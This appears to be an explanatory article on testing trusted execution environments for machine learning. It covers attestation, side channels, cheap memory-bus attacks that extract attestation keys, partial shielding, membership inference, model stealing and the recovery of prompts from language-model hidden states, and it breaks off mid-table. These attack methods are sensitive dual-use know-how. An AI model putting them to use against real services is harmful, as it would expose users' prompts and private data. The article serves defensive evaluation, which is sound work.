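# Evaluating trusted execution environments for machine learning through attack-based testing

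## What does a trusted execution environment protect when it runs machine learning?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer's processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. A program inside a TEE can work on secret data that the machine's owner cannot read. Companies use TEEs to run machine-learning models on rented servers, where a customer may not want the server's operator to read a prompt and a developer may not want the operator to copy a model. Researchers mostly judge this protection by attacking it. They try to rebuild the inputs, copy the model or find out who was in the training data, and report how often they succeed.

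Trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect data while a computer processes it. Encryption has long protected data on a disk and data crossing a network, but *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that a prompt sits in memory as plaintext while a model processes it. The generated text and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, do too. Without a TEE, anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can read all of it. The industry calls this protection confidential computing. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced it for a commercial service in September 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing something similar in November, and that smaller providers such as NEAR AI and Venice already advertise it.

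### Isolation, encryption and attestation

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of any program, and the hypervisor can read that of any virtual machine. A TEE prevents this through isolation, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines as the property that even these lower layers of software can neither inspect nor tamper with the protected computation. The protected area is called an enclave. The term originally referred to Intel's process-sized version, but it applies equally well to a whole virtual machine. Everything outside the enclave is the host: the machine, its operating system or hypervisor, and its operator.

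Encryption provides much of the protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes server designs in which each protected virtual machine has its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never holds the key, so copying the memory gives it only ciphertext. Disks and network cards are outside the protected boundary, so the virtual machine must encrypt anything it sends them.

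These protections don't help a remote customer who cannot tell whether the machine has a TEE. Attestation lets the customer check. As the enclave starts, the platform computes fingerprints of the software it loads, and the hardware signs a report of them with a key that never leaves the machine. The survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes how a verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a known-good reference. The customer should send secret data only after this verification.

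A valid report shows which code is running but doesn't show that the code is harmless. Allen and colleagues give the example of a medical question sent over a private channel to a program that forwards prompts to an insurance company. An enclave running that program would keep the operator out but still leak the question, so somebody has to read the source code and check that it matches the fingerprint. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid reports for a fake enclave.

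### Kinds of TEE and where they stand in 2026

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), from 2013, put an enclave inside a single process. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) note in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* that the user then has to trust only the processor and the code in the enclave, not the operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware that boots the machine. The early chips offered at most 128 MB of protected memory, and later server chips raised this to 512 GB per processor. Intel now plans to drop SGX after its Diamond Rapids server chips, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* in Tom's Hardware.

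Phones and small devices mostly use Arm's TrustZone. It divides the processor's time between a normal world and one secure world, which has its own small operating system and typically 16 to 64 MB of memory. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture allows many enclaves of flexible size.

On servers, the main approach is now the confidential virtual machine, in which the enclave holds an entire virtual machine with its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which Intel has included in every generation of its Xeon server processors since the fourth. AMD's is SEV-SNP, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory, guards it against tampering and attests with a chip-specific key, as *MemTrust* (2026) summarises. Existing software runs in either without rewriting. However, the user has to trust much more code, because the guest operating system and any flaws in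 it are now inside the enclave.

Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which a CPU enclave does not protect. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with its own TEE, a feature that became generally available in June 2024. The GPU's TEE depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which must first verify the GPU's signed report and agree on encryption keys with it. The two then encrypt the data they exchange. The H100 does not encrypt the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The next generation encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). NVIDIA now has a third version, in its Vera Rubin platform, that covers a full rack of processors.

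Speed is no longer much of an objection to using trusted execution environments on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same language models on the same machine with protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. Poorly configured ones lost 30 to 40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. Both work for a confidential-computing company, and they assumed the protection works rather than testing it.

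### One request from start to finish

Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service, described in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, for running private inference. A client connects over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and sends a fresh random challenge. Inside the enclave, the service hashes the challenge together with its TLS public key, a session number, a digest of the machine's boot log and a few other identifiers. The processor includes this hash in its signed report.

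The client then checks that

- the signature is genuine;
- the processor's security patches are current;
- the software is the software it approved;
- the hash matches this particular connection.

The challenge prevents the host from replaying an old report. The public key prevents it from passing along a genuine report from a real enclave while directing the client's encrypted connection somewhere else. If every check succeeds, the client sends its encrypted prompt through the host, which never holds a readable copy. The enclave decrypts the prompt, splits it into tokens (the word fragments that language models process), runs the model, turns the result back into text and returns it over the same encrypted connection.

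The checks are strict in practice. The model in this service included a private add-on from a second company, which ran its own checks before releasing the add-on's decryption key. When an automatic update changed three entries in the machine's boot menu, the verifier withheld the key, even though the processor was fully patched.

### What the host can still observe

The host still carries the encrypted packets, schedules when the enclave runs and manages much of its memory. It can therefore count packets, time the reply and, on some designs, watch which regions of memory the enclave accesses. These signals are side channels, which unintentionally carry information because they vary with the secret data. Li and colleagues state that attestation proves the identity of the software but does not limit this kind of leakage. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) treat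 TEE systems as keeping only content confidential, unless a design also hides its metadata. An observer may otherwise learn that a request happened, how long it was and how much work it took.

TEEs are also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. To protect very large memories with low overhead, current server TEEs encrypt identical data at the same location to identical ciphertext. Researchers with a device on the memory bus have used these repetitions to build a dictionary that maps ciphertext back to plaintext, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement acknowledges.

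A model's replies leave the enclave by design, and memory encryption does not limit what a recipient can learn from them about the model or its training data.

### Partial shielding

For years, running a whole model inside an enclave was often impractical. Mo and colleagues report that a network of several hundred megabytes did not fit into 128 MB of protected memory, and that swapping pieces in and out could make it 100 to 1,000 times slower. Memory has since become less of a constraint on servers, but CPUs still run models slowly. Li and colleagues ran the same 8-billion-weight model, with the same program, on a TDX machine and on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode. The TDX machine produced about 2 tokens a second and the GPU about 72. The TDX machine had only eight virtual processors, so a bigger server would narrow the gap but hardly close it.

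Partial shielding is a compromise that runs some of the model inside the enclave and the rest, called the offloaded computation, on faster hardware that the host can read. The simplest way to divide the work is by layer. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output, and a designer can keep the first few or the last few inside the enclave. The choice depends on which information needs protecting, because early layers hold the most about the original input and late layers hold the most about who was in the training data.

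Other designs send the heavy arithmetic to a GPU but disguise the data. Most of a network's work is multiplying a vector of intermediate values *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. The enclave picks a random vector *r*, sends *x* + *r* to the GPU and receives (*x* + *r*)*W*, which equals *xW* + *rW*. It then subtracts *rW*, which it computed beforehand, to get *xW*. If the enclave draws *r* uniformly from a finite number system and uses it only once, the masked vector reveals nothing about *x*. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes this as a pattern of masking, offloading and restoring that many systems share. The method works because matrix multiplication is linear, and nonlinear steps usually stay in the enclave. It hides the input but not the weights, which the GPU must have to do the multiplication. Designs that must hide the weights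 scramble them first and have the enclave undo the effect on the result. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes this approach for language models.

GPU TEEs have made partial shielding much less necessary in the newest data centres. It is still used where the fast processor has no confidential mode, especially when a company ships its model to run on somebody else's device. Some new partial-shielding designs, such as *SpliTEE* (2026), are meant for servers that pair a TEE with ordinary GPUs.

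### The secrets and the attacks on them

Four things need protection: the inputs users send, the outputs they receive, the model's weights, and membership, which is whether a given record was in the training data. These may belong to different people. Duy and colleagues distinguish the owners of the data, the model and the machine, any of whom may distrust the others. In *SpliTEE*, for instance, the company running the service must not learn the prompt, and the user must not learn the weights.

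Four kinds of attack recur in the research:

- Input reconstruction tries to rebuild the data given to a model from something the attacker can observe, such as intermediate values on an unprotected GPU. If it succeeds, the attacker has the photograph or the prompt, or a close likeness of it.
- Attribute inference tries to learn one private property of a person in the data, such as their age or an illness. The attacker does not need to recover the rest of the record.
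- Membership inference tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. That can be damaging by itself, since presence in a hospital's data set may show that someone was a patient.
- Model stealing tries to copy a model's weights or its behaviour. A common method is to send the model many queries and train a substitute on its answers.

An attacker's capabilities depend heavily on access. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights, its intermediate values and, during training, its gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights). Black-box access gives only the outputs, which for a classifier usually means a score for every class. Label-only access gives just the predicted class. Putting a whole model into an enclave denies the host white-box access, while partial shielding leaves the host with some of it. According to Mo and colleagues, almost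 all reconstruction attacks need white-box access, whereas membership inference works nearly as well from outputs alone. An enclave should therefore help a good deal against reconstruction and much less against membership inference.

It is harder to say how much a TEE helps. Mo and colleagues tabulated nearly forty systems that combine TEEs with machine learning, and almost every entry gives the change in running time, but the table has no comparable figure for the strength of the protection. Their survey found no standard metric for it. Developers usually offered a written security analysis, and those who measured protection did so mainly by carrying out attacks chosen to suit the attacker they had assumed.

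## How does the threat model decide which attacks to run?

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can observe or change, what they already know and what they want. Researchers choose attacks that fit it. The same system can pass a test under one threat model and fail under another, so an attack score is hard to interpret without the threat model used in the test.

### From a secret to an attack

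An evaluator can get from a threat model to an attack in four steps:

1. Name the secret, its owner and the adversary who wants it.
2. List what that adversary can observe and what they already know.
3. Choose the attack that best turns those observations into the secret.
4. Run the same attack on two reference systems: one with no enclave, and one with the whole model inside the enclave.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested partial shielding on phones and similar devices. It considered two secrets, the model's weights and which records were in its training data. The attacker was the device's user, who could read everything outside the enclave, download public models, and send the protected model a number of queries equal to less than 1% of its training data. The paper assumed that the enclave releases only a predicted label. To check that this was realistic,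 it examined 24 popular Android apps, all of which returned only a label.

These assumptions narrowed the choice of both attacks and systems to test. A standard way to infer membership uses a model's confidence scores, which this attacker never sees, so the attacker trains a copy on the model's labels and uses the copy's confidence scores instead. Slalom, a well-known design that masks the data it sends to the GPU, did not qualify for testing because it cannot prevent model stealing. Its exclusion is not a judgment of how well it hides inputs.

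The threat model should also state what the attacker already knows. For example, *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) specifies a host that has the base model's weights but cannot query the service or touch the hardware.

A partial-shielding design should score between the two reference systems in step 4, one with no enclave and one with the whole model inside an enclave. The gap between their scores is the most that shielding can achieve. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, model stealing was 4.24 times as accurate with no enclave as with the whole model inside one, while membership inference was only 1.36 times as accurate. An enclave could therefore protect much more against model stealing than against membership inference in these experiments.

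The fully shielded baseline still leaks some information through the labels the model returns. Suppose an attacker guesses membership correctly 60% of the time against a partially shielded model and 59% of the time against a fully shielded one, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Nearly all of the leakage comes from the labels, and moving more layers into the enclave would not fix it.

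The table applies the steps to some common cases.

| Secret (owner) | Adversary | Observation | Attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the user) | Host of a partially shielded model | Intermediate values on the GPU | Input reconstruction | Similarity to the original, or share of words recovered |
| Input (the user) | Host of a fully shielded model | Memory-access pattern, timing, packet sizes | Input reconstruction through a side channel | Share of words recovered |
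| Predicted class (the user) | Host of a fully shielded model | Memory-access pattern | Output inference | Share of classes guessed correctly |
| Membership (a person in the training data) | Customer with query access | Labels or confidence scores | Membership inference | Correct guesses, compared with chance |
| Private attribute (a person in the training data) | Server that combines model updates from several organisations | The updates | Attribute inference | Correct guesses, compared with guessing the commonest value |
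| Weights (the developer) | Owner of a phone that runs the model | Offloaded weights, and labels | Model stealing | Accuracy of the copy |
| Any of these | Person with physical access | Encrypted traffic between processor and memory | Extraction of the machine's signing keys | Success or failure |

### Why one test does not cover another secret

Mo and colleagues argue that choosing attacks to match the threat model leaves gaps. Researchers who protect inputs test whether an attacker can reconstruct those inputs and see no need to test membership inference. Those who protect membership, as in the phone system DarkneTZ, run only membership inference. Each test fits its own threat model, but its result doesn't show whether the other secret is safe.

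The two secrets concern different data. A scan that a hospital submits for diagnosis today was never in the training data, and the people in the training data may never have used the service. The secrets also leak in different ways, so a design that keeps the early layers inside the trusted environment could block reconstruction completely but do almost nothing to prevent membership inference.

The systems in Mo and colleagues' survey differ widely in what they are designed to protect. Of the 38 systems in its main table, two address only reconstruction and one addresses only membership inference. Nine address model stealing and no other attack on confidentiality. For half of the systems, the table lists protection against every attack on confidentiality. This claim is narrower than it sounds because, as Mo and colleagues reason, when one client at a time uses a server's enclave, the system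 has to protect only that client's property. If several organisations train a model together and each receives a copy, the model contains information about everyone's data, which makes defending against all the attacks very difficult.

Narrow tests can make sense because running every attack on every system would take a lot of resources, and many of the results would be irrelevant. A reconstruction test is good support for the claim that a host cannot reconstruct inputs, but not for a claim about privacy in general. Mo and colleagues therefore want developers to define the privacy they are aiming for in each use of a TEE, and to analyse how well they achieve it.

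### A hospital and three adversaries

Suppose a hospital sends chest scans to a classifier that a company runs on a rented cloud server. The company trained the classifier on scans from several other hospitals. The first layers run in an enclave, and the rest run on an ordinary GPU that the cloud operator can read. The hospital receives a diagnosis label.

The cloud operator may want the scan and can read the intermediate values on the GPU, so the evaluation should try to reconstruct the scan from those values and score the result by its similarity to the original. Without an enclave, the operator can read the scan directly. Even if the whole model runs inside the enclave, the operator can guess a typical chest scan, which will score fairly well because chest scans look much alike. A reconstruction counts as a leak only if it does better than that guess, for instance by showing this patient's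 tumour.

Another customer of the same company can submit their own scans and read the labels. They never see the hospital's traffic, so the reconstruction test doesn't apply to them, but they might try to learn whether a certain person's scan was in the training data, or to copy the classifier. The two baselines are identical here because the customer gets the same labels whether or not the company uses an enclave. The enclave therefore gives no protection against this adversary, and any defence has to come from the model or from limits on queries.

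A maintenance technician can open the server and may be able to extract the keys it uses to sign attestation reports by attaching a device to the memory bus. The hospital would then send its scans to an unprotected machine that looked like an enclave. The technician would not need a machine-learning attack, and every score would return to the unprotected baseline.

Suppose the company runs only the first test, and the reconstructions are no better than a typical scan. It can fairly tell the hospital that this attack does not recover scans from the GPU, but it has learned nothing about attacks by the other customer or the technician. The technician might work for the cloud operator, so a threat model that includes the operator but excludes physical attacks assumes an operator who controls all the software on the server but never opens its case. Some hospitals might accept that assumption,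 but they should know they are making it.

### Side channels that nobody tests

Many papers on partial shielding exclude side channels from their threat models. Zhang and colleagues treat everything inside the enclave as secure and say they follow earlier work. This is defensible because they wanted to know how much the offloaded computation adds to what an attacker learns, and a leak from the enclave itself would also affect a fully shielded model. Their comparison can be fair even if the scores understate how much both systems leak.

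The exclusion remains common. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a customer check that the model they requested produced the answer they received. Its threat model excludes side-channel, denial-of-service and physical attacks. The system aims to prevent tampering, so side channels matter less than they would if it were meant to keep prompts secret. Physical attacks matter more, because the customer's evidence is a report signed by the hardware, and an attacker who physically extracted the signing key could forge it.

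AMD has declined to cover side channels in its threat model, although it designs the hardware that produces them. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) and AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) each respond to research on side channels in confidential virtual machines. Both class the techniques as known behaviour outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP. AMD advised software developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data where appropriate. It also says that its newer Zen 5 processors address some of the leaks that the SNPeek researchers used.

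AMD therefore leaves much of the problem to software developers, while many machine-learning researchers assume the hardware has solved it. A model whose memory accesses vary with the prompt can pass a partial-shielding test, run on a platform that meets its specification, and still leak the prompt to the host.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Threat models also commonly exclude physical attacks, which researchers showed in 2025 to be far cheaper than many people had supposed. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing less than 50 euros to extract protected data from both Intel and AMD servers. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory.

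The poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of attack to servers with the newer DDR5 memory and reports that the equipment cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000, and operators of TEE services had often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

The consequences go beyond the data on one machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it they could sign reports for software running outside any enclave. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, which let them pass the checks for confidential GPU computing while running the work unprotected. One of the applications they broke was a front end for a language model. A user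 who checked the signature, the patches and the identity of the software would have found nothing wrong.

Both attacks exploit the repeated ciphertexts that server memory encryption produces. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that removing the repetition requires changing the processor's encryption hardware. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

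The vendors replied that the attacks were out of scope. AMD announced no mitigation for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) or for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) pointed out that it had described the limits of this encryption in 2021, and said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. But it recommended an optional integrity mode on recent processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. When TEE.fail appeared, Intel said its position had not changed.

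Vendors sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different weakness that required physical access to exploit, although it noted in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the weakness fell outside the threat model. That weakness was in firmware, which AMD can update, whereas the memory encryption engine is part of the chip.

The vendors were honest about excluding physical attacks, since they published the exclusion before the attacks appeared. They also designed server TEEs for data centres with locked doors and guards. But KU Leuven's researchers name data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as plausible routes to the hardware, and say their attack leaves no trace. Chuang and colleagues make the more basic objection that the vendors rely on the operator to keep the hardware physically secure, while many applications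 use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. The exclusion therefore removes much of the reason some customers had for choosing a TEE.

Since then, some services have begun checking where a machine is, accepting only servers in known data centres or, more strictly, only processors on an approved list. Intel also advises customers to find out how well the platforms they rely on are physically protected. Location checks would let the hospital rule out a server in a stranger's garage, but it would still have to trust the technician and whoever runs the data centre.

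### What a platform review tests

Security teams also attack the platform itself, rather than a model. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel's help in mid-2025. The reviewers concentrated on features added since the first version of TDX, especially live migration, which moves a confidential virtual machine to another server while it runs. The new version added nearly 35,000 lines of code to the TDX module, the Intel software that keeps the host out of confidential virtual machines.

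The team found five vulnerabilities. One let a malicious hypervisor fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and the other four could leak the TDX module's own confidential memory. Intel had fixed all five by the time the assessment appeared, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

The team tested isolation. The scope excluded applications that run inside the virtual machines and attacks that leak memory-access patterns. The test didn't include a model, so it produced no reconstruction or membership score. Even if the team had found no flaws, the hospital still wouldn't know whether its classifier's labels reveal who was in the training data.

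Tests of models, by contrast, assume that isolation works, so they miss flaws in the platform. On a server with the worst of the five flaws, a hostile host could have read the model and its inputs directly, and the fully shielded baseline would not have been shielded at all. The hospital therefore needs both kinds of test. It can act on the findings of the platform review fairly easily, because attestation reports include the security version of the TDX module. The hospital can refuse to send scans to a server that lacks the fixes, but it has no comparable patch for information revealed by a model's answers.

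### The threat models of deployed services

Companies that run private AI services must decide whether to accept the chipmakers' exclusions. Apple did not accept them for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles requests too demanding for a model on an iPhone or Mac. The threat model in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server, who may be able to extract data while the server processes it.

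Apple tries to make such attacks difficult. Staff inspect and photograph the components at high resolution before sealing each server, and check the hardware again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer watching. Apple also tries to limit what an attacker gains from breaking into one server. An outside company relays each request so that Apple's servers never see the user's network address. Each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, and the user's device encrypts the request so that only a small set of servers can read it. An attacker who controls one server might read a few requests but could not direct a chosen person's requests to it, a property Apple calls non-targetability.

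The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of it would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. A service whose threat model includes physical attackers now partly depends on hardware from a company whose threat model excludes them. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone, partly because of side channels. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the servers in use, and for components that could expose user data if compromised, it requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors. If that works as described, a stolen Intel key would not be enough to pass off a fake server as a real one. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer and promised an updated security guide later in the year.

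Outsiders can test some of these claims much more easily than others. Apple promised to publish the software for every production build, along with tools that simulate a server on a Mac. Researchers can use these to look for flaws in the software or ways it might retain a user's data, but they can't use a simulated server to test whether the factory inspections would catch a modified circuit board. Apple also promised researchers access to live servers in Google's data centres through its bounty programme. Google Cloud says that the two companies built an open-source host system for these machines so that outsiders can inspect it too.

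AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* lists three kinds of finding that the bounty programme pays for: accidental disclosure of data, compromise from outside through user requests, and attacks that use physical or internal access. These match Apple's threat model well, because the secret Apple aims to protect is the user's request. Whether a record was in the training data is a different secret, belonging to someone else, and a leak of it through an ordinary reply would be hard to place in any of the three categories.

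The security company Trail of Bits came close to this point in *PCC* (2024), which comments on the announced design without testing it. The company praises non-targetability as new to machine learning and says that it reduces the damage from hardware leaks. It also asks whether Apple will ever use the service to train models. If Apple did, users' requests would become training data, and an evaluator would have to test for membership inference too.

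## Can inputs be rebuilt from computation that runs outside the enclave?

Inputs can often be rebuilt if the enclave sends out unmasked values and the attacker knows the model or can run inputs through it. The host of a partially shielded model sees the values that pass from the enclave to the unprotected hardware, and those values depend on the user's photograph or prompt. By the mid-2010s, researchers could reconstruct images from the early layers of an image classifier. In 2025, two teams recovered most of the text of prompts from deep layers of large language models, which many people had thought were safe to expose.

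### Optimisation and decoders

Let *x* be the input, *f* the layers inside the enclave and *h* = *f*(*x*) the output that reaches the host. The attacker has *h* and wants to reconstruct *x*.

One method is optimisation. The attacker starts with a random guess *x*′, runs it through a copy of *f*, measures how far the result is from *h*, and changes the guess slightly to reduce the distance. Thousands of repetitions gradually pull the guess towards the input. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) gives the goal, for images, as finding the *x*′ that minimises

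distance(*f*(*x*′), *h*) + λ*R*(*x*′)

The term *R* penalises guesses that don't look like natural images, and λ sets its weight. The attacker needs this term because some layers discard detail, so many different inputs give almost the same *h*, and most of them look like static. Early attacks used hand-written rules for what a natural image looks like, while later ones search only among images that a generative model can produce.

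The other method is to train a decoder. The attacker runs many known inputs through *f*, records the outputs, and trains a second neural network to turn each output back into its input. The attacker can then invert a stolen *h* with a single pass through the decoder.

Optimisation requires the weights of *f*, while a decoder requires only a way to run inputs through *f* and see the outputs, plus training data that resembles the victim's. An enclave can in principle deny the host both the weights and the ability to run inputs through *f*, but many services run public models or lightly modified versions of them, and a host can often sign up as a customer and send its own inputs.

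### What the scores measure

Researchers score a reconstruction by comparing it with the original. The common scores measure different things, and each can mislead.

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (images) | Average squared difference between pixels, on a logarithmic scale | A recognisable face shifted by a few pixels scores badly, and a featureless blur can score well |
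| SSIM (images) | Similarity of local brightness, contrast and structure; 1 means identical and 0 means no structural similarity | The average over a whole image can hide one small, revealing detail |
| Token accuracy (text) | Share of positions with the right token | One extra word near the start pushes everything after it out of place |
| BLEU (text) | Share of short word sequences that also occur in the original | A wrong name in an otherwise correct sentence costs little |
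| Token F1 (text) | Overlap between the two sets of tokens | Order |
| Exact match (text) | Share of prompts recovered without any error | A prompt with one wrong word counts as a complete failure |
| Embedding similarity (text) | Closeness in overall meaning | Wrong dates, doses or account numbers |

Different measures of the same attack can give very different results. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rebuilt airline reviews with a token accuracy of 88% and a BLEU score of 0.84 out of 1, but recovered only 66% of the names and other key terms. A name often spans several tokens and counts only if every one is right. If the names are the secret, 66% is the relevant figure. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered none of their long medical prompts exactly, although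 their token F1 was about 97 out of 100. An evaluator who reported only exact matches would have called that attack a failure.

### Choosing how many layers to shield

Early designers of partial shielding worked mostly with image classifiers. They hoped to find a layer after which the intermediate values no longer revealed the input image, so that all later layers could run outside the enclave.

In *YerbaBuena*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2018) built an image-classification service on Intel SGX that kept the first layers and the final class labels inside the enclave. They chose the number of layers with a similarity test and did not run a reconstruction attack. Each layer of an image classifier produces a stack of feature maps, which can be viewed as images. The team ran these images and the original photograph through a second classifier and compared the resulting class probabilities using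 Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their baseline was the divergence between the photograph's class probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely. They accepted a split at a given layer only if every feature map from that layer onward diverged from the original by more than the baseline.

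By this test, shielding the first 4 layers of a 17-layer model, 3 of a 28-layer model and 21 of a 306-layer model was enough. The enclave then did between 11% and 30% of the arithmetic. The rule about later layers mattered in the 306-layer model, where some layers receive copies of much earlier outputs. Its score was 5.24 at layer 4, above the baseline of 3.00, but fell to 2.27 at layer 5.

The test checks whether a classifier can still recognise the photograph from the exposed values. Passing it does not prove that the photograph is unrecoverable, because a scrambled picture would also pass, and somebody who knew the scrambling could undo it. Gu and colleagues argue separately that the host cannot reconstruct inputs. The user encrypts the shielded layers, so the host lacks the weights it needs for optimisation. The enclave also rejects any input that does not carry the user's key, so the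 host cannot collect pairs of inputs and exposed values to train a decoder. This argument is reasonable for their case, in which a customer brings a proprietary model to a rented server. It is much weaker when the model is public or anyone can buy access.

Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019) ran a reconstruction attack in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*. Their system, Origami, masks the data it sends to the GPU for the first few layers, as Slalom does for every layer, and then runs the rest of the model without masking. To decide where masking could stop, they trained a separate decoder for successive layers of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, using a standard set of 50,000 photographs. Each decoder was a conditional generative adversarial network, in which one part generates an image from the layer's output and another is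 trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the first part towards realistic results.

The decoder rebuilt images well from layers 1 and 2, failed at layer 3 and succeeded again at layer 4. Narra and colleagues put the split at layer 6, and SSIM stayed below 0.2 for every layer past the seventh. The system ran VGG-16 12.7 times as fast as a version entirely inside SGX, compared with a speedup of 10 when every layer was masked.

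The decoder probably failed at layer 3 because it could not use the information in that layer's output. The information cannot have been gone, because layer 4 computes its output from layer 3's. A host that receives layer 3's output also runs layer 4, so it could attack layer 4's output instead. Narra and colleagues suggest that layer 3, which shrinks the feature maps, loses spatial relationships and that later layers recover them. A layer can make information easier to use, but it can't restore details of a particular photograph that its input lacks.

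Narra and colleagues noticed the problem and changed their procedure to accept a split only if reconstruction also failed at the next two layers. That would catch this case, but two is an arbitrary number, and a decoder that fails at three layers in a row may still be a poor one. They claimed that the adversary could not reconstruct the input even with unlimited queries, but their experiment supports this only for the decoder they built.

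A later attack, *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025), searches among the images that a diffusion model can produce. It rebuilt pictures from deep layers of a large vision model more accurately than earlier methods. Diffusion models, which are used in many image generators, have learned a lot about what pictures look like. That helps the attacker but makes the result harder to interpret, because the model can invent convincing detail. As with the guess at a typical chest scan in the hospital example, an evaluator should also score images that the same generator produces without access to *h*, and count only the improvement over them as leakage.

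### Why depth seemed to protect text

A language model turns each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer then updates the list. The updated list is called a hidden state. Dong and colleagues describe why people expected hidden states from deep layers to be hard to invert:

- Deep layers represent abstract concepts and prepare the next word, so they seem to have moved away from the wording of the prompt.
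- Text comes in separate tokens, so an attacker can't adjust a guess smoothly as they can with a pixel. Llama-3 has 128,000 tokens to choose from at every position.
- Passing through many nonlinear layers makes the search unstable, and it tends to settle on meaningless text.

Experiments seemed to confirm this. When Dong and colleagues applied an older attack to the second layer of Llama-2, it recovered no tokens.

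A search might fail for these reasons even though the prompt can still be determined from the hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models map different prompts to different hidden states, and that training preserves this property. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that gave the same hidden states. Recovery therefore has a single correct answer, and the remaining difficulty, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), is computing it efficiently.

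Rebuilding a prompt from hidden states is easier than it sounds because the hidden state at each position in these models depends only on the tokens up to that position. An attacker who knows the weights can try every token in the first position, keep the one that produces the observed state, and move on to the second. Qu and colleagues show that this procedure would recover the whole prompt. For a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, it takes at most 128 million trials, whereas testing every possible prompt would take 128,000 to the power of 1,000. Running 128 million trials on a large model is still a lot of work, so practical attacks first narrow down the candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that provably recovers the exact text in time proportional to its length.

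The proof applies to exact hidden states. If a system rounds them or adds noise, two prompts with nearly identical states could become impossible to tell apart, so experiments are still necessary.

### The 2025 attacks on hidden states

Both 2025 teams studied collaborative inference, in which several computers each run some of a model's layers and pass the hidden states to the next computer. Neither team attacked a TEE, but the host of a partially shielded model also sees hidden states when the enclave passes them to the GPU.

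Dong and colleagues search for embeddings, which can change smoothly, and then replace each one with the nearest real token. This direct search works well for shallow layers. Deeper in the model, its gradients become enormous, and at layer 16 of Llama-2 it achieved a token F1 of only about 8. For deep layers, the team instead builds each embedding from a few thousand basis vectors, which steadies the search and leaves far fewer unknowns than choosing among all the tokens.

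The table gives their results on 479 short prompts, none longer than 63 tokens, for the 32-layer version of Llama-2.

| Exposed layer | Search method | Token F1 (out of 100) | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
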